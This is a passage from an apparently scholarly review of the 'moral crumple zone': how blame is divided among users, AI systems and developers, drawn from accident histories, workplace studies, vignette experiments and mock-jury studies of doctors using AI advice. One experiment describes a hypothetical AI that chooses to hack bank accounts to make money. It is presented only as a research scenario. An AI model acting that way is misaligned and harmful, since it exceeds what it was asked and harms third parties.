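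Elish wrote before anyone knew how the criminal cases over Flight 447 and the Tempe crash would end, so their outcomes offer a small test of the concept. In Arizona, prosecutors pursued the driver and cleared the company, which roughly fits the concept. In France, the companies were convicted and the pilots' reputation recovered. The result was more mixed in Florida, where a jury in 2025 held Tesla partly liable for a fatal Autopilot crash although the driver had been distracted. Three outcomes are too few to establish a rate, but they show that the nearest human doesn't always end up with all the blame.

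Uber settled with Herzberg's family and, as Fortune (2019) reported, closed its testing programme in Arizona. It also made the Volvo's emergency braking available during self-driving and rewrote parts of its own software. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The company improved its system even though only the driver faced criminal punishment. Prosecuting the company might have made it do more, or might have made no difference.

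### Why the Therac-25 technicians escaped blame

The blame for the Therac-25 radiation machine's overdoses went to its manufacturer, although the technicians who operated it seem at first to be ideal candidates for a moral crumple zone. Each overdose occurred after a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands. The machine then released radiation while displaying an error that indicated it hadn't, and the technician, believing that the patient had received nothing, gave the dose again.

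Elish gives three reasons for this. First, the problem was discovered late, so there was no period in which the nearest person was the only available suspect. Second, the technicians could not have known that anything was wrong. Third, the machine failed to perform as designed. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, by contrast, Elish argues that the overall system responded to a mechanical failure as its designers had planned, and an accident happened anyway.

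All three reasons come from a single case, so it can't show which mattered most. Other accidents offer some support for each. The long French proceedings fit the idea that blame moves towards manufacturers when investigators have time. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX-8 fit the idea that it matters what operators could have known. Kroll and colleagues explain that Boeing had added a subsystem without telling pilots how it differed from an earlier version used in a military aircraft. After the fatal crashes that followed, the whole fleet stayed grounded for well over a year. The Tempe crash fits the last reason, because Uber's software did roughly what its designers had specified, but they hadn't planned for someone crossing where Herzberg did.

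Blaming the manufacturer didn't help the first patients harmed by the Therac-25. Kroll and colleagues say that operators and regulators ignored or played down reports of incidents because they were overconfident in the machine's design. The machine's problems were discovered slowly, which protected the technicians from blame but also left it in use.

Some of Elish's reasons make blaming the user less likely when the machine only gives advice, and others make it more likely. Harm from bad advice may go unnoticed for years, as when only an audit exposes a biased loan model, and that delay gives investigators time to look beyond the person who signed. But a wrong recommendation usually isn't a malfunction. If a developer has said that its model is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer is part of its normal performance and there is no broken part to find. The user, unlike the technicians, also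 usually looks as if they could have caught the error.

### Finnish workers who tested AI assistants

The closest example to an advisory system in Elish's paper is a lane-changing feature that Tesla proposed in 2015. The car would offer to change lanes, and the driver would have to approve the move by clicking the turn signal. In Elish's view, Tesla's approach left the human with all the responsibility while the company advertised the car's autonomy. Many office workers now have a similar job, approving text or recommendations that an AI tool has produced.

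Marta Choroszewicz, a researcher at the University of Eastern Finland, studied such workers through two and a half years of ethnographic fieldwork. She followed three cases of generative AI tools in two Finnish organisations, where staff tried out assistants similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot in administrative and frontline work.

Choroszewicz identifies five mechanisms that turn users of these tools into moral crumple zones. To illustrate these, suppose a benefits office is testing an assistant that drafts letters to claimants, and a caseworker has to check and send the letters.

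1. **The assumption of human oversight and liability.** Everyone takes it for granted that a person will review the output and answer for it. The letter goes out under the caseworker's name.
2. **Immature tools marketed as "sparring buddies".** If the assistant is a partner to bounce ideas off, a wrong draft seems like a normal part of the exchange rather than a defect in the product.
3. **Trial-and-error learning left to users.** The caseworker finds out that the assistant sometimes invents deadlines by catching one, or by failing to.
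4. **Limited transparency about how the tools were developed.** Without knowing what the developer tested, the caseworker can't tell which kinds of letter need the closest reading.
5. **Persuasive fallibility and the burden of vigilance.** The wrong drafts are as fluent as the right ones, so the caseworker has to stay alert all the time.

The first mechanism gives the user the duty to check, and the others make checking harder. Choroszewicz concludes that users in this position tend to shield the tools from wider scrutiny.

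If users do shield the tools, developers may come under less pressure to improve them. A caseworker who quietly corrects an invented deadline prevents a harm, but also a complaint that might have reached the developer. *Shaky Technology, Steady Momentum* (Choroszewicz and Rannisto, 2026), a study of how generative AI projects in the public sector survive setbacks, partly supports this idea. According to the University of Eastern Finland's summary, such projects often continue because people have persuasive justifications that make them hard to stop, and not because the tools work well. So customers may keep a poor tool, which weakens one source of pressure on its developer. But the study attributes the projects' survival to these justifications rather than to users who hide errors.

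The Finnish workers were also testing new tools. People trying out any new software expect faults and learn partly by experiment, so the second and third mechanisms may weaken once a product matures. The fifth could grow stronger, because it is harder to stay alert for errors as they become rarer.

The mechanisms in the fieldwork show who is likely to be blamed if something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence of actual blame than the accident histories, because a worker who expects to answer for a bad letter may never be punished for one. But the fieldwork also shows how a moral crumple zone can form before any accident, through ordinary decisions about how to introduce and describe a tool.

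### Workers who answer for a system's output

For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used in their jobs. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance, and five in management or in jobs organised by a scheduling system. Each had used a system for at least three months. The interviews took place at their workplaces and lasted about an hour and a half each. The workers also demonstrated how they used their systems.

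The five finance workers most resembled the loan officer in the opening example, but they had less power. An automated underwriting system approved or refused each loan, and the worker told the customer. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer recalled two friends in very similar situations who had applied for loans. The system approved one and refused the other, and the officer could only apologise. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt because of medical insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought these circumstances should count, but the system gave them little opportunity to enter such information.

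Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record", and use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for the general problem of answering for a decision that someone or something else made. This resembles a moral crumple zone, with two differences. The system had already decided, so the bankers weren't following advice. They also mostly described having to explain a decision, which is closer to answerability than to blame. A customer may be angry with a banker without believing that the banker did anything wrong.

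By contrast, the six doctors, whose systems did give advice, said they made the final decision and accepted responsibility for it. One radiologist said, "The human is still the gold standard." Their complaints were about missing information. The radiologist wanted the system to warn when its performance might be limited, for instance by the thickness or angle of the slices in a scan. Whether these doctors are moral crumple zones depends on how much that missing information restricts them in practice, which the interviews can't measure.

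Two of the management workers, a recruiting director and a marketing manager, could also in principle reject their systems' recommendations. In practice the recommendation was the starting point, and the recruiting director said anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the team. Staff faced more direct pressure when a system assigned their shifts or tasks. At one chain, someone came in to check whether the crew was following the system, and a supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored its output disrupted everyone else's work.

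These accounts complicate the idea that blame falls on people who follow AI advice. In the management jobs, workers had to defend departing from the system's advice but needed to give little explanation for following it. A worker who expects to be questioned for disagreeing has good reason to follow even advice that looks doubtful. If following it causes serious harm, the employer can still point out that the worker was free to refuse. The interviews covered everyday work, not the aftermath of a disaster, so we can't tell from them whether employers would say this.

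A larger project seems to have found similar pressure. *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology that three researchers reported in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. Employers expected workers to justify decisions that an AI had made. If workers had no way to go on learning from the people who heard their explanations, this duty often pushed them towards agreeing with the AI.

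Lee and colleagues deliberately chose contrasting workplaces, and each role they describe appeared mainly in one sector. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of working in a hospital or a bank. They also spoke only to workers, not the managers, customers and patients who would assign blame.

The study does not compare these jobs before and after the AI arrived. Long before machine learning, bank staff had to explain refusals that head office or a credit score had decided. One branch manager did say that the system now does what staff used to do, which suggests that some authority had moved to the machine. To find out whether the AI changes who gets blamed, researchers would need to keep the harm the same and vary only the source of the advice.

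## Experiments on how people divide blame between a human and an AI

In most experiments on who gets blamed when an AI is involved, participants read a short invented story (a vignette) in which something goes wrong, then rate how responsible each party was. In some studies, people hold a human more responsible when an AI is involved, and in others less. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what each study used as a comparison and whom it allowed participants to blame.

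### The same error with an AI or a human partner

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Greg Nyilasy and colleagues ran four studies with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who assessed loan applications in a team of two. The employee's partner was an AI system for some participants and a human colleague for the rest. An audit then found that the team had made an error, but nothing in the story showed which of the two had caused it.

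Participants answered by moving a slider between the two team members. A score of 100 put all the responsibility on the employee, 0 put it all on the partner, and 50 split it evenly. The table shows the employee's average score.

| Study | Participants | Error | Who the employee was | With an AI | With a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
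| 2 | 602 in both versions | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans that clients couldn't afford | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 601 in both versions | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | | Discriminatory lending | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

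In every comparison, participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI, by about 7 to 13 points. (The paper's summary table lists the largest difference as 14, but the averages in its text give 13.) The seriousness of the error had no detectable effect, with similar scores for falsifying a client's finances and misnumbering a file.

The effect also appeared when participants imagined themselves as the employee, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Participants in the fourth study still did this, giving themselves about 9 points less than they gave another employee, whether the partner was a human or an AI. But replacing the human colleague with an AI raised both scores by a similar amount, so the difference between judging oneself and judging others probably doesn't explain why studies disagree.

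In the first study, people took more responsibility with an AI partner than with a human colleague, but they still put slightly more on the AI than on themselves. Answers also varied much more when the partner was an AI. In the second study, most people who read about two humans split responsibility fairly evenly, while answers from those who read about an AI varied widely. The average of 65 therefore includes many people who put nearly all the responsibility on the employee and some who mostly blamed the AI.

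Nyilasy and colleagues think the employee gets more responsibility because people see an AI as less autonomous, or less free to make its own decisions. In the second study, they asked participants which team member had more freedom to plan the work and make decisions without consulting anyone. Participants rated the employee as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and those who saw the employee as more autonomous assigned the employee more responsibility. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect.

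This evidence is weaker than it may sound because the researchers measured perceived autonomy but didn't vary it, and they asked about it after the question on responsibility. Participants who had just blamed the employee might have justified that answer by describing the employee as freer. A better test would tell some participants that the employee could overrule the AI and others that the bank forbade it.

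Another possible explanation is that people don't blame an AI because they think it has no mind. In the fourth study, participants rated how well the partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. The AI scored about 3.6 out of 7 and the colleague between 4.6 and 5. But these ratings didn't predict how much responsibility people assigned, so they couldn't explain the effect. The third study found no support for the idea that working with an AI makes people feel less valuable and accept blame to compensate. Since the researchers tested autonomy and mind in separate studies, they didn't compare the two explanations directly.

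They also didn't preregister the studies, which would have meant recording their predictions and planned analysis before collecting data. Preregistration keeps researchers from picking whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The first study's result barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other three results were much clearer, and the same pattern in all four studies is unlikely to be due to chance. The main doubt is about what the slider measured.

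### Does the human's blame rise, or does the machine's fall?

A slider that divides blame between two parties can't show whether participants blamed the employee more or only blamed the AI less than they would have blamed a colleague. An older study of car crashes, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), measured blame for each party separately. Its data came from 2017, when few people had any experience of self-driving cars. Participants read about cars with a main driver and a second driver who was supposed to correct the main driver's mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine.

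In one story, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the second driver fails to swerve, so both have made a mistake. Participants rated, out of 100, how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings. Human drivers scored about the same whether they shared the car with a machine (73 to 78) or another human (about 74). Machines scored lower alongside a human (53 or 57, depending on which of them was the main driver) than alongside another machine (about 68).

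If people with these opinions had used the bank study's slider and divided the responsibility in proportion to their ratings, they would have put the human at about 56 to 59 when working with a machine and 50 when working with another human. That shift of 6 to 9 points is similar to the smaller effects that Nyilasy and colleagues found, even though their ratings of the human's own blame barely changed. So the participants in the bank studies may have thought no worse of the employee who worked with an AI, and just found the AI harder to blame than a colleague.

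If the human's blame rises, the human is absorbing blame that belongs elsewhere, as in a moral crumple zone. If only the machine's blame falls, the human is no worse off, but less blame reaches the machine and perhaps its maker. Awad and colleagues were more worried about the makers, predicting that juries would be too lenient towards car companies when both drivers had made mistakes. They predicted that this would weaken the pressure to improve designs, and suggested that safety regulation might have to fill the gap. They didn't test whether juries or companies behave this way.

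### An AI adviser compared with no adviser

The bank employee and the human driver both shared control with a machine. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, found that people hold an AI partly responsible even when it only gives advice. Their vignettes described a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching. The driver's car had an AI assistant that was either switched off or gave advice through speech or a vibrating steering wheel. The cars crashed in one set of stories but not in another.

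Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant separately on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, the driver's rating was 28 points lower if the assistant had been on, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The driver still scored 68 points more than the assistant. It made no difference whether the advice came as speech or vibration, which suggests that a human-sounding voice isn't what makes people hold an AI responsible.

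Participants gave the AI much more credit than blame. When the driver avoided a crash, they rated the active assistant's responsibility 137 points higher than an inactive one's, and roughly equal to the driver's. The result comes from a single driving scenario, but if it holds for other advisory systems, a developer's reputation would gain more from good advice than it would lose from bad advice.

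Longin and colleagues concluded that drivers share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary warning device. Their evidence is stronger for the machine's responsibility than for the driver's. In a smaller follow-up study, the device's responsibility rating didn't rise when it was on, unlike the AI's. But the driver's rating fell by 17 points, a drop the researchers couldn't distinguish from chance in their main analysis. People might therefore hold a driver somewhat less responsible when a warning device is on, whether or not it uses AI.

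The fall in the driver's responsibility could be consistent with the bank studies because the experiments used different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had AI advice with one who had none, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared a person who had an AI partner with one who had a human partner. A person could get less blame with an AI adviser than with no adviser, but more than with a human adviser.

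An experiment needs all three conditions to check this, and *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) included them. Unusually, it also used real money to test whether people act on their judgements of blame. In an earlier stage, people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to an environmental cause. Some first read advice from a human or from GPT-4, a language model, and others had no advice. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points to punish these decision-makers, who lost three points for each point spent.

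Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing someone who had made the selfish choice without advice. If the person had followed selfish advice, participants spent 4.33 points when the adviser was an AI and 4.35 when it was a human. Advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and its source made almost no difference. The study was large enough to rule out an average difference between AI and human advice of more than about a third of a point. Participants did rate people who followed AI advice as slightly more responsible than those who followed human advice, a difference in the same direction as in the bank studies.

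This is somewhat reassuring for people who follow AI advice, because it suggests that a small difference in ratings may not lead to a difference in penalties. But each participant judged every combination of advice and behaviour, so they could easily see that the researchers were comparing AI with human advice, and some may have treated the two alike to be consistent. The largest possible penalty was also only £2.40, whereas a manager deciding whether to dismiss a nurse has much more at stake, including the manager's own reputation.

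The decision-makers also knew the consequences of their choice. The advice encouraged them to be selfish but didn't mislead them. Someone who follows a wrong dosage recommendation has the additional excuse of not knowing it would cause harm. People might therefore be more lenient towards that person, or harsher because the harm is worse.

### When people blame the AI more than the human

People readily blame a machine when it clearly made the mistake. In another of Awad and colleagues' stories, a human is driving safely until the machine overrides the steering and hits a pedestrian. The machine scored 84 for blame and the human 19. When the roles were reversed and only the human made a mistake, the human scored 87 and the machine 16. The human received much more blame than the machine only when the human had made a mistake, whether or not the machine had also made one.

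That helps explain the bank studies, in which participants didn't know who had caused the error and had to rely on their assumptions about employees and AI systems. The result might have been very different if an investigation had identified the AI as the source. Bad advice is usually a less clear case, since the system made the first mistake but the user could have caught it. It most resembles the story in which a machine drives towards the pedestrian and the human fails to correct it.

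Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied what happens when someone deliberately breaks the law. They review earlier research and find it mixed. Among the studies from 2025, for example, one found that people held AI systems more responsible than humans in everyday collaboration, while another found similar blame for both in healthcare. In their own experiments, British and American participants read about a user, an AI system and the hacking of bank accounts. They rated each party separately from 0 to 100, and the story varied who chose to commit the crime:

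| Story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human asks the AI to make money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The human tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| The AI tells the human to hack accounts, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the human to make money, and the human chooses hacking | 94 | 25 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime. When one party ordered it and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whether the human gave the order or carried it out. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse an instruction and an AI as much less free. Nyilasy and colleagues explain the bank studies in a similar way.

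The story in which the AI tells a human to hack accounts is the closest to advice. The human got most of the blame, but the AI still got a substantial score of 57. The AI got a low score only when it set a harmless goal and the human came up with the crime. The enabling framing would predict a low score in the hacking story too, since the human was the one who acted. So participants seem to have distinguished between an AI that recommends a harmful act and one that merely sets events in motion.

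However, everyone knows that hacking into bank accounts is wrong, so the human in this story is more like a rheumatologist who should have recognised a dangerous dose than a patient who couldn't have known. None of the experiments described here varied only how easily the human could have spotted the AI's error. Such an experiment would be the most useful test of a moral crumple zone, because the existing ones show that people blame the user, but not whether they make enough allowance for a user who had little chance of checking.

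### Adding the developer to the list

The bank studies and the driving study by Longin and colleagues gave participants no way to blame the company behind the AI. Participants who thought the company was at fault could blame only the AI or the human user. The answer options can therefore affect how much blame the user seems to get.

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the hacking story. In the version where the AI chose to hack accounts, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger. In the version where the user ordered the hacking, the developer had run the tests but ignored the results to release the product sooner. Participants judged the developer a major cause of the harm in both versions. Ratings of the user fell compared with the earlier experiments, even though this story also said the user had left the AI unsupervised. They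 fell especially when the user had only asked the AI to make money. Ratings of the AI stayed about the same.

The user's blame ratings also fell in an experiment that had no developer, so learning of a developer's carelessness may not explain why people blame the user less. When the researchers in that experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame dropped from 50 to 28, although the user had done nothing differently. Adding more candidates for blame may be enough to make each one seem less important, even when people rate each on a separate scale. To isolate the effect of carelessness, researchers would need to compare a careless developer with a careful one.

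People also divide blame differently when they can no longer assign any to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault among a victim, a user, the company that deployed an AI, and the AI itself. They then told participants that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide it again. Of the 97 answers that had put some fault on the AI, 71 gave part of that share to the user or the victim instead of giving it all to the company. Some of this came from scaling up the remaining shares to total 100%, but in about a quarter of the answers, the user or victim gained more than scaling alone would explain. A survey that lets people blame the AI may therefore underestimate how much blame the user would get in a process where only people and companies can be blamed.

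The crash study offers the most direct evidence that a human's involvement can protect a company from blame. In their second experiment, Awad and colleagues asked some participants to rate the car and others to rate its manufacturer, then combined the answers. When a fully autonomous car failed to avoid a pedestrian, the combined blame score was 76. When a human was supposed to supervise the car and also failed to react, it was 60. The car made the same mistake both times, so the presence of a human who could have corrected it seems to have reduced the blame by 16 points.

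The finding is limited because it comes from an online survey about a fatal crash, and a human who fails to take the wheel isn't the same as a doctor who accepts a recommendation. The effect also disappeared when the researchers changed the story to a dilemma in which the car would hit either one pedestrian or five, and people blamed humans and machines about equally. The protective effect may therefore depend on people thinking the human made an obvious mistake.

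### What happens when users feel less responsible

If blaming users protects developers, relieving users of responsibility might put more of it on developers. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by asking users about their own responsibility. In a preregistered experiment, 274 people watched videos of a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. For each situation, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI left some people with all six options but limited others to four, two or one by blocking actions it had classified as unsafe.

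In the first nine situations, the AI left the correct action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's on separate seven-point scales.

People with only one option felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with four or six. The ratings of the developer didn't differ significantly between any of the groups. (The abstract says the same of the AI's ratings, but the detailed results report a difference between the groups with one and six options.)

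So the responsibility that users no longer felt didn't pass to the developer. This fits the argument that responsibility isn't a fixed sum, and it suggests that excusing users won't automatically make people demand more of developers. People may instead feel that nobody is very responsible. The experiment could have missed a small rise in the developer's ratings, though, because Faas and colleagues chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect. They also asked only the people operating the drone. An outside observer, or the victim of a crash, might be quicker to blame a company.

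The experiment also showed that the group with one option felt less responsible than the others, even though they could reject it. Across all the groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone. A loan officer who can only accept or reject a single recommendation has a similar choice, and might feel less responsible than a customer or an auditor thinks they should. Any blame that follows would then seem especially unfair.

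Having a second option restored participants' feeling of responsibility, even though neither option could prevent the final crash. Participants couldn't have known that, so they weren't being irrational. But the result means a company could make users feel responsible by giving them a choice that has no effect on the outcome. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices", which they argue shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

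In this experiment, the additional choice also made the drone less safe. Over the first nine situations, people with one option made better decisions than any other group, while those with two did no better than those with six. This was partly because the simulated AI never blocked the right answer. If a real system sometimes did, a second option could let users correct the mistake.

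## Mock-jury studies of doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Jurors in an American malpractice trial decide whether the doctor took reasonable care, whereas participants in many of the blame experiments rated blame from 0 to 100. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked potential jurors to judge a doctor who had received AI advice. The researchers knew of no earlier experiment of this kind on precision medicine, in which doctors tailor treatment to the individual patient.

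### Accepting or rejecting a recommended dose

Tobia and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of 1,356. Most of those excluded had failed comprehension checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved system, Oncology-AI, to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. In all four versions, the treatment harmed the patient.

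Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating means a lower risk of liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The table shows the average ratings from both studies.

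| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

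(The later paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Some legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed unusual AI advice would face more legal risk, because malpractice law favours standard care. The 2020 participants did prefer the standard dose, but they cared more about whether the doctor had followed the AI's advice. Following it raised a doctor's score by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. So a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice seemed slightly more reasonable than one who gave the standard dose against its advice.

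When Tobia and colleagues asked participants how important the AI's advice and standard care had each been to their judgments, 77% rated both at or above the midpoint of the scale. The averages therefore don't seem to combine two opposing groups, one that cared only about the AI's advice and one that cared only about standard care.

The advice was wrong for the patient in both versions where the doctor accepted it, and right in both versions where the doctor rejected it. Participants may therefore have been reacting to the doctor rejecting correct advice, rather than to disagreement with an AI as such. To separate the two, the experiment would have needed a version in which the doctor rightly rejected bad advice but harmed the patient with some other treatment.

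The American ratings followed the same order in 2023, but the AI's support raised them by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI systems became more common. The smaller increase is only weak evidence against that prediction, because the two studies recruited and screened their participants differently.

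Tacconelli and colleagues included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. These doctors were more lenient than the public overall, but they also gave their lowest rating to the colleague who had rejected standard advice. Whether the dose was standard had no clear effect on their ratings. The sample was small and came from four university hospitals, but the results don't suggest that leaving these decisions to experts would remove the advantage of agreeing with the AI.

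### Missing what the AI found

The dosage experiments had no version without an AI, so they can't show whether following its advice protects a doctor from blame or rejecting it adds to the blame. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues included a version without AI in a study of radiologists published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed lung cancer. They said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. The table shows the share who said no, which the researchers counted as siding against the radiologist.

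| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

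A radiologist's defence fared much worse with mock jurors when the AI had flagged the missed bleed than when no AI was used. It fared slightly better when the AI had missed the bleed too than when no AI was used, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Participants became more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates, especially in the brain bleed case. If half of the AI's alerts are false alarms, dismissing one looks less careless. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein attributes this shift to people's tendency to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" until someone tells them otherwise.

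That explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI sound very reliable. Participants told that the AI rarely overlooks anything may have concluded that a bleed it missed must have been hard to see. In either case, the radiologist had done the same thing, and a fact about the product changed people's verdicts. A doctor's legal risk may therefore depend partly on whether the developer measures the AI's error rates and whether the jury hears them.

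### Reading the scan once or twice

The same team used a brain bleed case again in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In it, 282 people read about a 50-year-old patient with signs of a stroke. The doctors needed a scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a stroke drug that can make a brain bleed worse. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

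In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided against this radiologist. In the other version, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, and 74 of 140 (53%) sided against the radiologist. That is close to the 56.3% who sided against a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study. Reading the scan twice seems to have removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, even though the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

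Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study didn't examine why people judged the two radiologists differently. They may have given credit for the extra effort, valued an opinion formed without the AI's influence, or both. The double reading changed both factors, so a version in which the radiologist looked twice after the alert would help to separate them.

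Bernstein acknowledged in an interview with AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer. A hospital that bought the AI to save time would give up some of that time for better legal protection. It is also unknown whether reading twice would protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too.

### Why a doctor might defer to wrong advice

Baird told Penn State that biases like these discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." In Baird's view, this caution causes patients anxiety and leads to unnecessary follow-up tests.

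A doctor's legal risk is the chance of harm multiplied by the chance of being held liable if harm occurs, and the mock-jury studies measure only the second. Suppose jurors would hold a doctor liable for 60% of the harms that followed rejected advice but only 30% of those that followed accepted advice. Rejecting the advice would then reduce the doctor's legal risk only if it cut the chance of harm by more than half. A doctor who is sure that the AI's dose is dangerous should therefore reject it for legal as well as medical reasons, but one who thinks another dose would be only slightly safer has a legal reason to accept the AI's.

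Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021) raise a similar concern in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, their reply to the first dosage study. They expect doctors to rely on AI more if they are shielded from liability when they use it, even when its advice is counterintuitive. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that doctors are also less likely to depart from an AI's conclusion when the AI examines the images first, which may add to this effect. The AI also went first in the single-reading version, in which three quarters of participants sided against the radiologist who disagreed with it.

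There is less evidence that doctors respond to this incentive. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used an AI tool to detect brain bleeds. Of these, 21 (32%) worried about their legal position when they overrode the tool, and only four said they examined a scan less thoroughly after it had found nothing. The survey didn't measure whether legal worry changed anyone's diagnosis.

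Doctors may be able to protect themselves without deferring to the AI. Sánchez discusses a recommendation that they record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, giving a reason other than the fact that the system produced it. Jurors might treat a good written reason for dismissing an alert much as they treated the second reading, though none of these experiments tested this.

The radiology studies also didn't test how jurors judge a radiologist who accepts a false alarm. Their radiologists all missed something that was there, so we know only roughly how jurors judge one who dismisses a true alert. If an AI flags a bleed that doesn't exist and the radiologist agrees, a stroke patient may not get t-PA in time and may be left disabled. Jurors might judge that radiologist as harshly as one who dismissed a true alert. The dosage studies suggest that jurors might be lenient, but choosing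 a chemotherapy dose is a different kind of decision.

### From individual votes to verdicts

Participants in the dosage and radiology studies read a short written case and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other before deciding. Cheng and Shroff (2025) point out in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that participants in the 2025 radiology study received far less detail than real jurors would. Tobia and colleagues note that a trial would normally include experts arguing for and against the decision to follow the AI.

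A filmed trial can make these experiments more realistic by including testimony and cross-examination, although watching a film doesn't reproduce jury deliberation. In *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2006) sent 1,000 jury-eligible adults a DVD of a malpractice trial about a doctor's diagnosis. There were eight versions of the trial, and in some of them the doctor had used a simple scoring tool.

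The dosage results are the least like a verdict, because participants rated how reasonable a decision was. Doctors whose decisions were rated 5.09 and 4.55 might both win their cases. The radiology studies asked a yes-or-no question, but only about whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. To win, a patient would also have to prove that the error caused the injury.

Deliberation could make the differences between individual votes either larger or smaller. Suppose a court drew 12 jurors at random from people like those in the 2026 study. A majority would initially side with the patient about 94% of the time after a single reading and about 47% of the time after a double reading. If juries usually reach the verdict their initial majority favored, a gap of 22 percentage points in individual votes could become a much larger gap in verdicts. But a persuasive expert could also change most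 of those votes.

Even rough predictions of what jurors would do can affect real cases, because most malpractice claims settle and each side's estimate of what a jury would decide influences how much it will offer or accept.

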